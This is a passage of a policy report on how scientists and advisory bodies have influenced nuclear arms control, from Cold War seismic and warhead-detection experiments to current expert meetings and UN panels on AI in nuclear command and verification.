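Gorbachev suspended Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985. The Reagan administration did not join him, arguing that the Soviets had probably broken an earlier limit on the size of tests and that verification had to improve first. At a workshop in Moscow in May 1986, Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, proposed that scientists from both countries run seismic stations together near the main test sites in Kazakhstan and Nevada.

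Velikhov, by then a close adviser to Gorbachev, obtained his government's approval within a week. Cochran (1987) recounts in *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* that NRDC raised about $1 million in three weeks and that the first station opened on 9 July.

That month Velikhov said the authorities had agreed to let Soviet scientists work with the Americans independently, according to the newspaper report *Soviets to monitor U.S. nuclear tests on site*. But on the day the station opened, the Communist Party leadership adopted the CPSU Central Committee resolution *On building seismic stations in close vicinity to the USSR and USA* (1986), which put Velikhov in charge of the Soviet side and ordered an interview with him in Pravda and television coverage of the American scientists.

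By the end of August the team had three stations, each about 200 kilometres from the test site. The Soviets then drilled boreholes 70 to 100 metres deep to keep more sensitive instruments away from surface noise. The stations recorded background noise, earthquakes, industrial explosions and American tests in Nevada, but no Soviet tests. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, it insisted on switching the stations off around each explosion, and a military official flew in to seal the instruments. In the first weeks the stations were off about half the time. Cochran did not think this defeated their purpose, which was to show that such stations could confirm the absence of secret tests. The shutdowns also gave NRDC advance notice of Soviet tests, which the Soviets had never announced before.

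The rock at the Soviet test site makes an explosion there look larger than an equal one in Nevada. American officials had not corrected enough for this, so they overestimated the size of Soviet tests and accused Moscow of exceeding a treaty limit of 150 kilotons. Recordings of American tests made in Kazakhstan helped correct the error. A seismic wave weakens by the same amount between Nevada and Kazakhstan in either direction. Because the US government knew the size of its own explosions, it could use the recordings to measure this loss and adjust its estimates of Soviet tests. The first results suggested that the Soviets had kept to the limit.

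The US government issued an export licence for the project's equipment in little more than a week, but would not let the Soviet seismologists visit the proposed Nevada stations unless they first watched an American test and a demonstration of the government's preferred measuring method. The Soviets refused, and chose the sites in California from slides, maps and rock samples. Officials also objected that the visitors did not represent the Soviet government, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986). The two teams installed three stations around the Nevada site in April 1988.

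The effect on Congress is easier to trace. Christopher Paine, a congressional aide who had attended the Moscow workshop, worked with Representative Edward Markey on a measure to stop American tests above one kiloton as long as the Soviets did the same. The House passed it in August 1986. Von Hippel and his co-authors attribute the vote to the dramatic impact of Soviet openness. They took part in these events, but Paine's involvement supports their account. The Senate was not ready to force an end to testing until 1992, when a new law stopped American tests and required the government to negotiate a comprehensive ban. By then the Soviet Union no longer existed, so the stations can hardly have been the main reason.

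Kai-Henrik Barth titled his 2006 article on the arms control scientists of the 1980s *Catalysts of Change*. The word "catalysts" suits the stations because they sped up a change that was already possible. Gorbachev had stopped nuclear testing before NRDC made its proposal, and many members of the House wanted the United States to do the same.

### A warhead on the Black Sea

In 1987 American and Soviet leaders agreed to run experiments on verifying limits on nuclear cruise missiles at sea, but no experiments followed. In 1988 Velikhov and Cochran decided to run their own. Soviet scientists disagreed about how far away instruments could detect a warhead. One academician claimed kilometres, while a joint study by Soviet and American scientists estimated tens of metres.

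On 5 July 1989 the cruiser Slava lay off Yalta with one nuclear cruise missile in its launch tubes. The guests included the chief Soviet arms negotiator, three American congressmen, and reporters from the New York Times and the Washington Post. In *The Black Sea Experiment*, Cochran (2011) relays an account he got through von Hippel, in which the director of a Soviet weapons laboratory later said that Gorbachev had ordered the military to make the warhead available over the director's strenuous objections.

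Uranium and plutonium emit gamma rays at characteristic energies. The American team placed a germanium detector, which sorts gamma rays by energy, about 70 centimetres from the centre of the warhead. They had permission to record for ten minutes, with a KGB officer watching, but extended this to about 24 by adding "setup" and calibration periods. *Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead* (Fetter, Cochran and colleagues, 1990) reports that the team identified uranium-235 and plutonium-239, and estimates that the detector could have done so from four metres away.

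Plutonium also emits neutrons, and neutron detectors on two Soviet helicopters picked up the warhead from about 70 metres. Cochran later learned that the Soviets had already used this system to spy on American ships. Two large truck-mounted Soviet detectors found nothing. A crew could hide a warhead from all of these methods by putting it behind shielding or near a ship's reactor.

The Americans concluded that a short measurement would not reveal sensitive details of a warhead's design. Russian weapons laboratories disputed this. Cochran was later told that scientists at Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, had compared the measurements with a library of American designs and worked out the general type of the Soviet warhead. He did not think this harmed Soviet security. But the outsiders had underestimated what specialists with secret knowledge could infer from their data.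 Outsiders who published test results from a military AI system could make the same mistake.

Soon afterwards Cochran told General Colin Powell, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, that he thought the Soviets would take tactical nuclear weapons off their surface ships if the Americans did the same. Cochran based this on private talks with the Soviet negotiator. That December, Powell rejected the idea, partly because there was no effective way to verify it. Less than two years later, in September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would remove these weapons from its surface ships, and Gorbachev made a similar pledge the following week.

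Cochran had therefore judged Soviet intentions correctly. But the experiment is unlikely to have caused the two pledges, because it was meant to make verification possible and they included none.

A conversation at another unofficial workshop had a clearer effect. In Washington in October 1991, the physicist Thomas Neff suggested to Viktor Mikhailov, a Soviet deputy minister of atomic energy, that the Soviet Union dilute uranium from surplus warheads and sell it as reactor fuel. Mikhailov liked the idea, Neff publicised it in the New York Times, and officials in the Clinton administration and members of Congress came to support it. Under the resulting agreement, Russia diluted 500 tons of weapons-grade uranium from roughly 20,000 warheads between 1993 and 2013, which supplied about half the fuel for American nuclear power stations. The agreement suited both governments because Russia needed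 money and the United States was worried about theft.

### Today's meetings on AI

| Meeting | Convener | Funder | Participants | Method | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normandy P5 Initiative | Strategic Foresight Group; Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) | Future of Life Institute and others | Experts from the five NPT nuclear-weapon states | Four roundtables from 2022 to 2024; online meetings | Conveners' summaries; a policy brief |
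| US-China dialogue on AI and national security | Brookings Institution; Tsinghua University | Not named in Reuters' report | American and Chinese security experts | Meetings between two national groups since 2019 | Proposals by two participants, September 2026 |
| AI-NC3 Initiative | Institute for Security and Technology (IST) | Not named in its June 2026 announcement | Academics, AI specialists, retired officers, contractors, US officials | Four working groups and an executive committee | Recommendations due in late 2026 |
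| Global Nobel Laureates Assembly | Two groups campaigning against nuclear war, with the Vatican as host | Not named in the declaration | More than 200 people, including laureates, clergy and AI company staff | Three days of public panels and closed meetings, July 2026 | Rome Declaration |

The Normandy P5 Initiative is the closest of these to official nuclear diplomacy. Its conveners also consult the P5's disarmament ambassadors, according to the Strategic Foresight Group's *Roundtable on AI-NC3 Interface* (2024). In December 2023 the participants recommended a joint declaration that a human would always remain in the loop for nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). They also wanted AI on the agenda of the P5 Process, according to GCSP's *P5 Experts' Roundtable on Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2023).

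In June 2024 the experts discussed why governments had made so little progress. The P5 were "cautious" about the subject, according to GCSP's *P5 Experts Roundtable* (2024). The reasons included confidentiality, competition, a belief that the technology was immature, and denial that there were any risks. The participants considered the P5 Process the obvious place for talks but wanted governments to send "the right people". The summary does not define that phrase, but it adds that officials need to know more about the technology and AI specialists need to know more about law and politics.

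The conveners published separate accounts of the December 2024 roundtable that differ on the main technical question. According to GCSP's *High-level Roundtable on the Interface Between Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command* (2025), the experts held that militaries should not use neural networks at all, least of all in nuclear systems. In the Strategic Foresight Group's account, "probabilistic" AI, which would normally include neural networks, could help detect threats if officers had another source to compare it with. Both conveners had reason to simplify, since GCSP acknowledges that the participants held conflicting views. But a diplomat who read only one account would misunderstand what the experts had agreed.

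GCSP's version also contains a technical mistake. It justifies the ban partly by calling neural networks "non-deterministic", but a trained image classifier normally gives the same answer whenever it receives the same image. The danger is that it may misclassify an unfamiliar image.

The process also led to a policy brief by the Future of Life Institute and the Strategic Foresight Group, *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025). It proposes regular technical meetings of the P5 and a meeting of senior leaders at least every two years.

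The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue involves only the United States and China. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes proposals that two participants published in September 2026, shortly before a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi. Melanie Sisson of Brookings wants only humans to have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other side's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai wants the two governments to rule out AI that decides on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. He also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the governments cannot use the term to justify different degrees of automation.

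Jiang also proposes a military hotline for incidents involving AI, such as one in which one side's defensive software responds automatically to suspicious activity and the other side mistakes the response for an attack. But Chinese officials did not answer American calls during the balloon incident of February 2023. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University explains that Chinese officers will not talk until their leaders have agreed on a response, which can take days. An exchange between automated systems could be over in minutes, so a hotline would help only if the duty officers already had permission to share useful information.

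IST's initiative is closer to an advisory project for the United States than to talks between rivals. Its four working groups cover competition in AI, foreign perspectives, technical development, and norms and governance. Representatives of the Pentagon, STRATCOM and industry sit on the executive committee, and the results will go to American officials and AI companies, according to IST's *Meet the Executive Committee Members, Working Group Co-Chairs, and Working Group Experts* (2026). The foreign perspectives group includes researchers who specialise in China, Russia, India and Pakistan, but the project gives them no channel to those governments. IST therefore has a better chance than the other three meetings of influencing American practice, but less chance of changing what other countries do.

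The Nobel laureates' assembly had the most participants. Two organisations that campaign against nuclear war initiated it, one of them International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW), according to IPPNW's *Global Nobel Laureates Call for the Abolition of Nuclear Weapons* (2026). Clarke's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (2026) reports that staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI took part. In the Rome Declaration, *Humanity at the Threshold* (Global Nobel Laureates Assembly, 2026), the participants call for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command. The declaration does not define "reckless", and no government thinks its own plans are reckless. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) notes that the laureates' 2025 declaration from Chicago was more specific, and argues that the new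 one will matter only if governments and companies turn it into practical safeguards.

A much smaller meeting in Rome the day before the assembly produced more proposals that engineers could use. The 20 specialists Pugwash invited, some of them from industry, suggested restrictions on silent software updates, stronger authentication of orders, and technical interlocks, which block an action until certain conditions hold. Pugwash's *Rome workshop on AI and Nuclear Weapons* (2026) also states that, to have meaningful control, a person must understand the system, have an independent assessment to compare it with, and have the time and authority to reject its advice. These points would make a reasonable agenda for a negotiation, although the participants did not adopt them as a consensus.

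### Did such talks prepare the 2024 statement?

Unofficial talks may have contributed to the American and Chinese presidents' statement of November 2024 on human control, and are more likely to have done so than to have contributed to any other recent agreement on AI and nuclear weapons. The Normandy experts had recommended a joint declaration in December 2023 and said in June 2024 that one should be achievable. The Brookings-Tsinghua group had been meeting for five years by then, and Reuters writes that its work "helps inform official discussions".

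The organisers of the Normandy meetings do not claim credit for the 2024 statement, however. The Strategic Foresight Group describes the discussions between governments as "parallel" to its own, and says that its experts met in December to consider how to make the presidents' agreement work. The experts had instead asked for a declaration by all five powers covering the whole of NC3. Reuters mentions the 2024 statement only as a principle that the new American and Chinese proposals build on. It does not say that the dialogue helped to produce the statement, and no official from either country appears to have said so publicly.

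The US government did not need outside experts to suggest ruling out AI for nuclear decisions. Chris McGuire had proposed this at the White House in 2021, and the three Western nuclear powers promised human control in 2022. Why China agreed in 2024 remains unexplained. Chinese experts may have returned from unofficial meetings and told officials that the Americans were serious, or the Chinese leadership may have decided for reasons of its own. Reports by the Chinese participants could answer this, but such reports tend to stay secret for a long time. Evangelista was able to study the Soviet ones only after the Cold War.

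### Talking without authority

Critics object that participants in unofficial talks cannot commit their governments and may only repeat official positions. The Cold War provides good evidence for this. China controlled its Pugwash delegation to serve state interests, and Czechoslovak scientists could not take part independently. American critics called the organisation a Communist front, while Soviet hardliners thought it served Western imperialism. In the early 1960s the US State Department also forbade some scientists who advised the government to pursue separate contacts with Soviet colleagues through Pugwash.

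Defenders reply that governments permit these meetings because nobody there can commit them. A government can listen to a proposal, or have one of its scientists suggest one, and disown it if it goes badly. Neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly endorsed the Brookings-Tsinghua proposals, but both can study them without defending them. This works only if the participants have some connection to people in power. Millionshchikov valued Pugwash because it brought together people who knew the problems well and could unofficially inform the responsible parts of their governments. American participants sometimes kept in close touch with the White House to show their foreign colleagues that they were worth talking to.

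Scientists in the 1980s also held demonstrations. Cochran and Velikhov had learned that officials pay little attention to even good papers, and much more to a demonstration attended by journalists and politicians. The current meetings on AI have mostly produced papers.

It is also unclear whether anyone in today's meetings has the access that Velikhov had to Gorbachev. Evangelista asked in 2023 whether Chinese scientists have privileged access to their leaders, and whether those leaders could follow their advice against the wishes of the security establishment. He also noted that Americans and Chinese are in contact far more often than Americans and Soviets were, so a Chinese scientist returning from a meeting with Americans may have less new information to give the leadership.

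## How do official scientific advisory bodies on weapons work?

States create official scientific advisory bodies to answer questions put to them and report to a conference or assembly, whereas governments can ignore the recommendations of an unofficial meeting without reading them. Several official bodies advise states on weapons, and their members formally serve as individuals. None is specifically assigned to study AI in nuclear command, but their rules show how much independence governments have been willing to accept.

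### The chemical weapons board

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague verifies that states comply. The convention provides for a Scientific Advisory Board of independent experts. Member states nominate candidates, and the OPCW's Director-General appoints 25 of them for three-year terms. Most of the questions the board answers come from the Director-General, who passes its answers on to member states. Nearly every country belongs to the convention, including seven of the nine that have nuclear weapons. Israel has signed but not ratified it, and North Korea never joined.

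The board gets much of its information from briefings. Outside speakers gave seven briefings at one session, on subjects such as persistent nerve agents, drones and machine learning, according to OPCW (2024). Staff from the organisation's laboratory and inspectorate also spoke. Inspectors can tell the board what they need from science without disclosing what they saw at a particular factory. A drafting committee works on the text, and members also met in subgroups for the report to the convention's fifth review conference, according to OPCW (2023).

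The organisation can set up a temporary working group for subjects that need other specialists. Its group on AI grew out of two earlier meetings. In April 2024 the organisation discussed AI with IBM, Google DeepMind, Accenture and academics, according to AiXist Consortium (2025), a non-governmental group. That October it held a conference in Rabat with the Moroccan government, and the working group began its mandate on 1 January 2025 (OPCW, 2025). The group had 15 members.

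The group was instructed to examine what AI newly makes possible and to consider both opportunities and risks. Slides by OPCW (2026) list further topics, including the limits of the technology, tools the organisation could use itself, and signs of AI misuse. The members divided the work among four subgroups, which covered the prediction, synthesis and production of chemicals; data quality; combining data; and simulation and training. An Austrian colonel led one of the subgroups, so a member who serves as an individual may still work for a government.

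The group held three formal meetings in 2025. The second was at a Chinese AI centre in Shanghai, according to OPCW's *Summary of the Second Meeting of the Scientific Advisory Board's Temporary Working* (2025). China could host three days of talks on AI and chemical weapons fairly comfortably because it has renounced those weapons. The final report, OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), appeared about 15 months after the group's mandate began and contains about 120 pages of findings. It is still unclear what member states will do with it.

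### From a question to a decision

In an older case, the organisation wanted to know how to make chemists, teachers and students aware of the convention, and gave the question to a temporary working group on education and outreach. The group finished its work in 2014. The following year, member states created a permanent Advisory Board on Education and Outreach, a step that *The Scientific Advisory Board* (2024) credits to the working group. The new board's secretary now briefs the scientific board on its work.

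This advice was easy to follow because a board on education costs little and does not restrict what any state may do with chemicals. A dispute over incapacitating drugs was harder to resolve. In 2002 Russian forces ended a hostage crisis in a Moscow theatre by pumping in an aerosol of drugs related to the anaesthetic fentanyl, and more than 100 hostages died. The convention allows police to use some toxic chemicals, but states disagreed about whether these drugs were among them.

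The Scientific Advisory Board could answer the technical part of that question. Nobody can control how much of an aerosol each person in a building inhales, and the dose that makes someone unconscious is too close to the dose that kills. In December 2021 the member states decided, by 85 votes to 10 with Russia opposed, that the convention does not permit police to use such drugs in aerosol form. The technical point had been clear for years, but the decision came only when a majority was willing to outvote the objectors. Russia could have blocked it alone under the consensus rule of the NPT review conferences.

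### The prohibition treaty's advisory group

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is the first nuclear weapons treaty whose parties have set up a scientific advisory group, according to Lewis and Mian (2025) in *The Scientific Advisory Group for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear*. Patricia Lewis and Zia Mian co-chair the group. Researchers at Princeton University, including Mian, suggested it in 2019. The parties agreed to it in 2022, and it began work in February 2023.

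*Institutionalizing scientific and technical advice for the effective implementation of the Treaty* (United Nations, 2022) sets out the group's terms of reference. Member states nominate candidates, and the president of their meeting appoints up to 15 after consulting them. Members serve as individuals and receive no salary. The terms give preference to people who are "supportive of the objectives of the Treaty". This preference is reasonable for a body that helps carry out a ban, but it gives a nuclear-armed government an easy reason to dismiss whatever the group finds.

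The group's terms do not give its members access to secret information. None of the treaty's parties has nuclear weapons, so the most relevant secrets belong to states outside it. The group can still do a good deal with public sources. Member states can request advice or order it at their meetings, and the group can also propose subjects itself.

The group's most important result so far has been to prompt a new UN study of the effects of nuclear war. In its first substantive report, in October 2023, it advised the treaty's members to request one. They took the proposal to the General Assembly in 2024, which adopted it with only France, Russia and the United Kingdom voting against. The Secretary-General appointed a panel of scientists in July 2025, less than two years after the group's recommendation, although Mian dates the original idea to about a decade earlier.

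That success did not depend on nuclear-armed states, but some of the group's later recommendations would require them to act. In 2025 it suggested that states notify others of nuclear exercises, consider limiting them, and suspend them in regions where nuclear-armed states are in a crisis. Of the group's advice, this is the most relevant to early warning, since a duty officer might mistake an exercise for preparations to attack. But the treaty's members hold no nuclear exercises, so they can only call on other states to follow it. They can act on other advice themselves, such as training their own scientists to model the effects of nuclear weapons, or helping Kiribati study the contamination left by more than 30 British and American tests.

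Lewis and Mian list nuclear engineering, verification, meteorology, public health and environmental science as examples of the expertise the group looks for. They do not mention machine learning. The group could add that expertise through a temporary working group, which its terms allow, or through its pilot network of outside scientists, which had 24 members in 2025.

The members' terms expire on the last day of the treaty's first Review Conference, according to the UN disarmament office, UNODA. Mexico's *Review process of the mandate and terms of reference* (2025) proposed consultations on the group's future, including how to pay for it. In March 2025 the treaty's states parties agreed to a review, according to Reaching Critical Will's *TPNW Meeting of States Parties sets out the next phase of work* (2025).

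The conference opened in New York on 30 November 2026 and was due to end on 4 December. The treaty then had 75 parties and 26 further signatories, and delegates were working on an action plan for the next five years, according to UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026). Participants also raised the risks of AI in nuclear command, according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference*. Press reports from the opening days do not mention a decision on whether the advisory group would continue or receive a mandate on AI.

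### Two UN panels

The panel created on the group's advice has 21 members. Its mandate covers the physical effects and social consequences of a nuclear war over days, weeks and decades, at every scale from local to planetary, according to United Nations' *Secretary-General Announces Members of Independent Scientific Panel on Effects of Nuclear War*. The General Assembly set the panel's question and will consider its report in 2027. Global Issues' *A High-Level Panel of Scientists to Review Deadly Threats from Nuclear Weapons* (2025) notes that the UN last did a comparable study in the late 1980s. On 30 April 2026, during the NPT conference, governments, scientists and campaigners discussed the panel's future work at a consultation described in Human Rights Now's *Report on the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference II* (2026).

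This subject hardly depends on secrets. Climate scientists can calculate how soot from burning cities would cool the atmosphere without knowing how any warhead works, and agronomists can then estimate the effect on harvests. These researchers have to assume how many weapons would be used and where they would fall, but they can publish results for several cases. Three nuclear powers opposed the study anyway, so secrecy is not the only reason such states resist outside scientists. They may also dislike how the findings would affect the political debate, and they would have the same reason to resist a public assessment of AI in early warning.

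The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence has the most open selection process of the bodies discussed here. The General Assembly appointed its 40 members to three-year terms on 12 February 2026. The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's digital technology office had first reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, according to Xinhua (2026). Members serve in a personal capacity, and the panel will report annually on AI's opportunities, risks and effects on society, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

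The UN's scientific panel on AI has most of what it would need to study AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), but the General Assembly limited it to the non-military domain when creating it in 2025. Some of its findings, for example on how image classifiers fail, could still be useful to nuclear negotiators. But a delegation could not ask the panel what those findings mean for a warning centre, and would have to find someone else to work that out.

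### Verification experts nominated by governments

The UN also uses groups of governmental experts, in which selected states each nominate one person. Two such groups have worked on how to verify nuclear disarmament, the first in 2018 and 2019 and the second in 2022 and 2023. The first included experts from all of the P5. The General Assembly sets each group's question, and the experts negotiate a report they can all accept. The second group adopted its report by consensus in May 2023.

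A "governmental" expert need not work for a government. Andreas Persbo, who directs the non-governmental organisation Open Nuclear Network, took part in the second group, and his organisation writes that all participants contributed in their personal capacities. A government that wants independent advice in such a group can therefore send an outsider, but it can also send a diplomat who reads out the national position, since the phrase "personal capacity" does not prevent this.

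The second group discussed whether a more technical group should succeed it, according to the United Nations' *Final report of the Group of Governmental Experts*. In late 2025 the General Assembly created one, the Group of Scientific and Technical Experts on Nuclear Disarmament Verification. Its 21 members will hold four two-week sessions in Geneva and Vienna between January 2027 and September 2029, according to the resolution in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026*. Member states nominate candidates, and the Secretary-General chooses among them for technical expertise, with attention to geography and gender.

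The new group's rule for agreeing on a text suits a disputed technical subject better than plain consensus does. The experts should try to agree, but if they cannot, each may add their own view to the report. One member of a group that needs consensus can have a finding removed or reworded until it means little, whereas under this rule the finding can stay in the report with the objection next to it. Readers could then see whether the experts divided by nationality, as the Americans and Soviets did over seismic data in 1959.

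The resolution passed by 170 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, so at least five of the nine nuclear-armed states either supported it or did not vote. The nuclear-armed states received it much better than the resolution on AI in nuclear command in the same session. One likely reason is that, under the resolution, the experts' participation does not prejudice national positions in later negotiations, so a government can let a scientist agree to a verification method and still reject that method in a treaty.

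The group's suggested topics include declarations of weapons, the removal and dismantling of warheads, delivery vehicles, and the conversion of nuclear material with classified characteristics. The last topic requires the experts to work out how inspectors could confirm something they are not allowed to see, although the resolution gives the experts no access to secrets. AI in NC3 is not on the list. The group approves its own programme of work and might discuss AI as a tool for inspectors, but a study of warning software would be hard to fit into a mandate about disarmament. Eight weeks of meetings in almost three years would also be too few to keep up with new AI models.

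### The Princeton proposal

In May 2026, Princeton scientists Betre, Mian and Patton argued in *The Security of All Peoples* that the NPT review should use advisory work already under way. They want the treaty's members to invite the UN panel on nuclear war to brief a full session of their next preparatory meeting. They suggest the same for the World Health Organization, which is studying the effects of nuclear war on public health. Members would then hear the findings in the official programme, whereas side events reach only the delegates who choose to attend.

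Betre and her colleagues also suggest that each government name a contact point among its scientists to coordinate research on the effects of nuclear war, and ask its national science academy for a research plan. The plan would build on a 2024 statement in which the academies of the G7 countries accepted a responsibility to develop and communicate the evidence. Betre and her colleagues particularly want to involve scientists from the Global South. They argue that people everywhere would suffer the effects of a nuclear war on climate and food, even though only a few governments decide whether to fight one.

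Betre and her colleagues expect science to give states common reference points and show why countries without nuclear weapons have a stake in the outcome. They do not expect it to supply "consensus where politics has failed to produce it", and their caution was justified when the 2026 review conference ended a few weeks later without an agreed document. A briefing at the next preparatory meeting is still possible, but one determined government could make even that difficult.

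Another weakness of their proposal is how few people are behind it. Mian and Patton helped propose the prohibition treaty's advisory group. Mian co-chairs that group, which recommended the UN study, and both now want NPT members to hear the results. This isn't improper, and the General Assembly made the decisive choice by a large majority. But French or Russian diplomats could say that one small circle of disarmament supporters asked for the evidence and is now promoting it. The best answer would be evidence from more countries and institutions, which Betre and her colleagues already want.

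The science academies of France and Britain signed the G7 statement in the same year that their governments voted against the UN study. Academies can therefore contribute when their governments will not, although the Russian and Chinese academies are not part of the G7 group.

Princeton's scientists raised AI at the same conference, in a 5 May session on emerging technologies and nuclear risks. They have not proposed a panel on AI, and their method would only partly work for this subject. NPT members could get a briefing on how AI models fail, but not on which models the nuclear-armed states use.

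### Independence and access

| Body | Who sets the question | Who chooses the members | What members work from | Place of the nuclear-armed states | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPCW Scientific Advisory Board | Mostly the Director-General | Director-General, from states' nominees | Published science; briefings by staff and outsiders | Seven of nine belong to the convention | Education board created in 2015; AI report in 2026 |
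| Prohibition treaty's Scientific Advisory Group | Treaty members, or the group itself | President of the members' meeting, from states' nominees | Mainly public sources | None has joined | Led to the UN panel on nuclear war |
| UN panel on the effects of nuclear war | General Assembly | Secretary-General | Public science and consultations | France, Russia and the United Kingdom voted against it | Report due in 2027 |
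| UN scientific panel on AI | General Assembly, excluding military uses | General Assembly, after an open call and UN review | Public research | All are UN members | Appointed in February 2026 |
| Governmental experts on disarmament verification | General Assembly | Selected governments | What governments choose to share | All of the P5 took part in the first group | Consensus report in 2023; more technical successor created |
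| Scientific and Technical Experts on Nuclear Disarmament Verification | General Assembly | Secretary-General, from states' nominees | Past research and whatever states share | All may nominate candidates | First session due in January 2027 |

All six bodies use some version of the formula that members serve as individuals, so it does little to distinguish them. It matters more who can keep a critical scientist out. In the governmental groups, each state selects its own participant. In the prohibition treaty's group and the new verification group, a state can refuse to nominate a scientist, but another state could nominate them. The UN panel on AI took candidates from an open call, which further weakens any single government's control.

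On nuclear weapons, states have mostly had to choose between an independent advisory body and one that includes the nuclear powers. The prohibition treaty's group is free to recommend anything, but it advises none of the states that run nuclear command systems. The governmental groups have included those states, whose nominees can remove anything unwelcome from a consensus report. An independent body can still put an idea on the agenda, as the prohibition treaty's group did with the nuclear war study, and a governmental one can show which ideas the nuclear powers will tolerate. Neither kind has yet produced a critical finding about nuclear weapons that the nuclear powers later accepted.

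The chemical weapons board largely avoids this choice, since most nuclear-armed states belong to its convention and the board's members still serve as individuals. But the same design may not work for AI in NC3. The chemical board advises states on how to carry out a ban they have all agreed to. Nuclear-armed states have no such agreement on AI, and scientists could not judge whether a warning system meets a commitment to human control until governments had defined "human control".

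A body modelled on the new verification group looks more promising, provided it receives narrower questions. For example, if it ran the test for shared errors on public classifiers, an American and a Russian expert could sign the same results and each record separately how much overlap in errors they consider safe. But the model is untried. Russia or the United States might nominate only officials, or nobody, and the first session in 2027 will give some indication of whether that happens.

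Any such body would also need money. The UN limited another recent expert group to 15 participants because of its finances, according to a UNODA notice. Inviting major powers, including China, France, Russia and the United Kingdom, did not solve the funding problem. Unpaid experts need an employer who lets them take part, which favours officials and academics at rich universities. AI specialists are especially expensive to recruit, and many work for companies with an interest in the body's conclusions.

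Scientists can try out an advisory body before governments agree to create one. The Biological Weapons Convention has no scientific advisory body comparable to the OPCW's. In February 2024 the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, brought 38 technical experts from 32 countries to Trieste to act as one and assess how AI affects biological security. According to InterAcademy Partnership (2024), they produced the kind of report that a real advisory body might submit, and they stressed the need to keep reviewing the technology. Academies could test a panel on AI in nuclear warning in the same way, and diplomats could use its report to decide whether they wanted a permanent one.

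## How have outsiders worked on secret nuclear systems?

The official advisory bodies on weapons mostly work from published science, so they rarely have to deal with military secrets. Outsiders who wanted to examine AI in NC3 would face secrecy from the start. Governments have occasionally found ways to work around secrecy for other nuclear systems. They have practised inspections on a mock weapon, developed instruments that reveal a single fact about a hidden object, and given a few outsiders access to classified information.

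### A mock bomb in Norway

In 2007 Britain and Norway began to study how inspectors could check that a state had dismantled a nuclear warhead. The state wants to protect its designs, and the NPT forbids nuclear-weapon states to help others acquire the bomb, so inspectors must not learn how the warhead works. Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) describe their project as the first collaboration in this field between a nuclear-weapon state and a state without nuclear weapons. The British defence ministry and the Norwegian foreign ministry paid for it, according to Hoibraten (2011). VERTIC, the verification non-profit, helped start the exchange in late 2006 and followed the planning as an independent observer.

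Norway and Britain swapped roles. Norway played Torland, a nuclear-armed state that was dismantling its last ten "Odin" bombs. British specialists played inspectors from Luvania, which had no nuclear weapons. The mock bomb contained cobalt-60, a radioactive metal, in place of plutonium. The exercise took place in Norway, in an invented laboratory with generic rooms that any weapons complex might have, so no real British weapon or building was involved. Playing inspectors also gave the British some experience of being denied access.

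The inspectors toured the laboratory in December 2008 and returned in June 2009 to follow one bomb through its dismantlement. They worked under "managed access", a set of agreed rules for letting people without security clearance into a sensitive building. The hosts checked the inspectors' identities, took their phones and watches, and searched each person with a metal detector. Guards escorted them past covered equipment and areas marked as off limits. The inspectors wrote in numbered notepads, which the hosts read before releasing any notes. Host staff took the measurements with host equipment while the inspectors watched. The inspectors could use their own computers only in an office outside the secure area.

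The inspectors had to make sure that nobody removed or swapped the radioactive core while the inspectors were away. They swept the rooms with radiation monitors and then sealed the rooms. Because the hosts supplied the seals and could have kept duplicates, the inspectors added glue mixed with glitter, which sets in a random pattern that is very hard to copy. They photographed each pattern and later flicked between old and new photographs to spot any change.

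Several things went wrong:

- Some seals began to peel off the painted walls, and the vehicles proved almost impossible to seal.
- Torland had too few staff. At times the inspectors outnumbered their hosts, and some had the chance to take measurements unsupervised.
- Covered tools that the hosts needed for the dismantlement could not be sealed, and the covers could have hidden a container for stolen material.
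- Both sides thought they had settled most details after the first visit, but then had to negotiate many more.
- Nobody checked that the host's equipment was genuine. The players only pretended to have done so.

The inspectors could follow a sealed container from room to room, but none of their methods could confirm that it had held an Odin bomb in the first place. This was the most serious gap, which Norway and the United Kingdom call the "initialisation problem".

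Both teams nevertheless reported high confidence that they had met their obligations. The two governments conceded that they had no agreed way to measure this confidence, and noted that the teams had become friendlier during the week, which may have contributed to it. After 2010, "confidence in verification processes" became one of the project's three research areas, according to the UK-Norway Initiative's *The United Kingdom Norway Initiative* (2015).

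The British said that their Norwegian colleagues had challenged long-standing opinions. VERTIC's role was to give other states an account that did not come from either government. Its director, Andreas Persbo, added his own observations to the two countries' briefing at an NPT meeting (Reistad, Burjan and colleagues, *Presentation on the UK–Norway Initiative on Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement Verification*, 2009). VERTIC later published an independent report, according to the EastWest Institute (2010). But VERTIC was not a complete outsider, because it had helped to set up the project.

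Britain's defence ministry also invited British Pugwash to review the ministry's previous ten years of work on verifying the dismantlement of nuclear weapons. Although British Pugwash campaigns to abolish these weapons, its reviewers had significant access to the work (Anderson, Beach and colleagues, *Verification of Nuclear Weapon Dismantlement*).

### A device that shows only red or green

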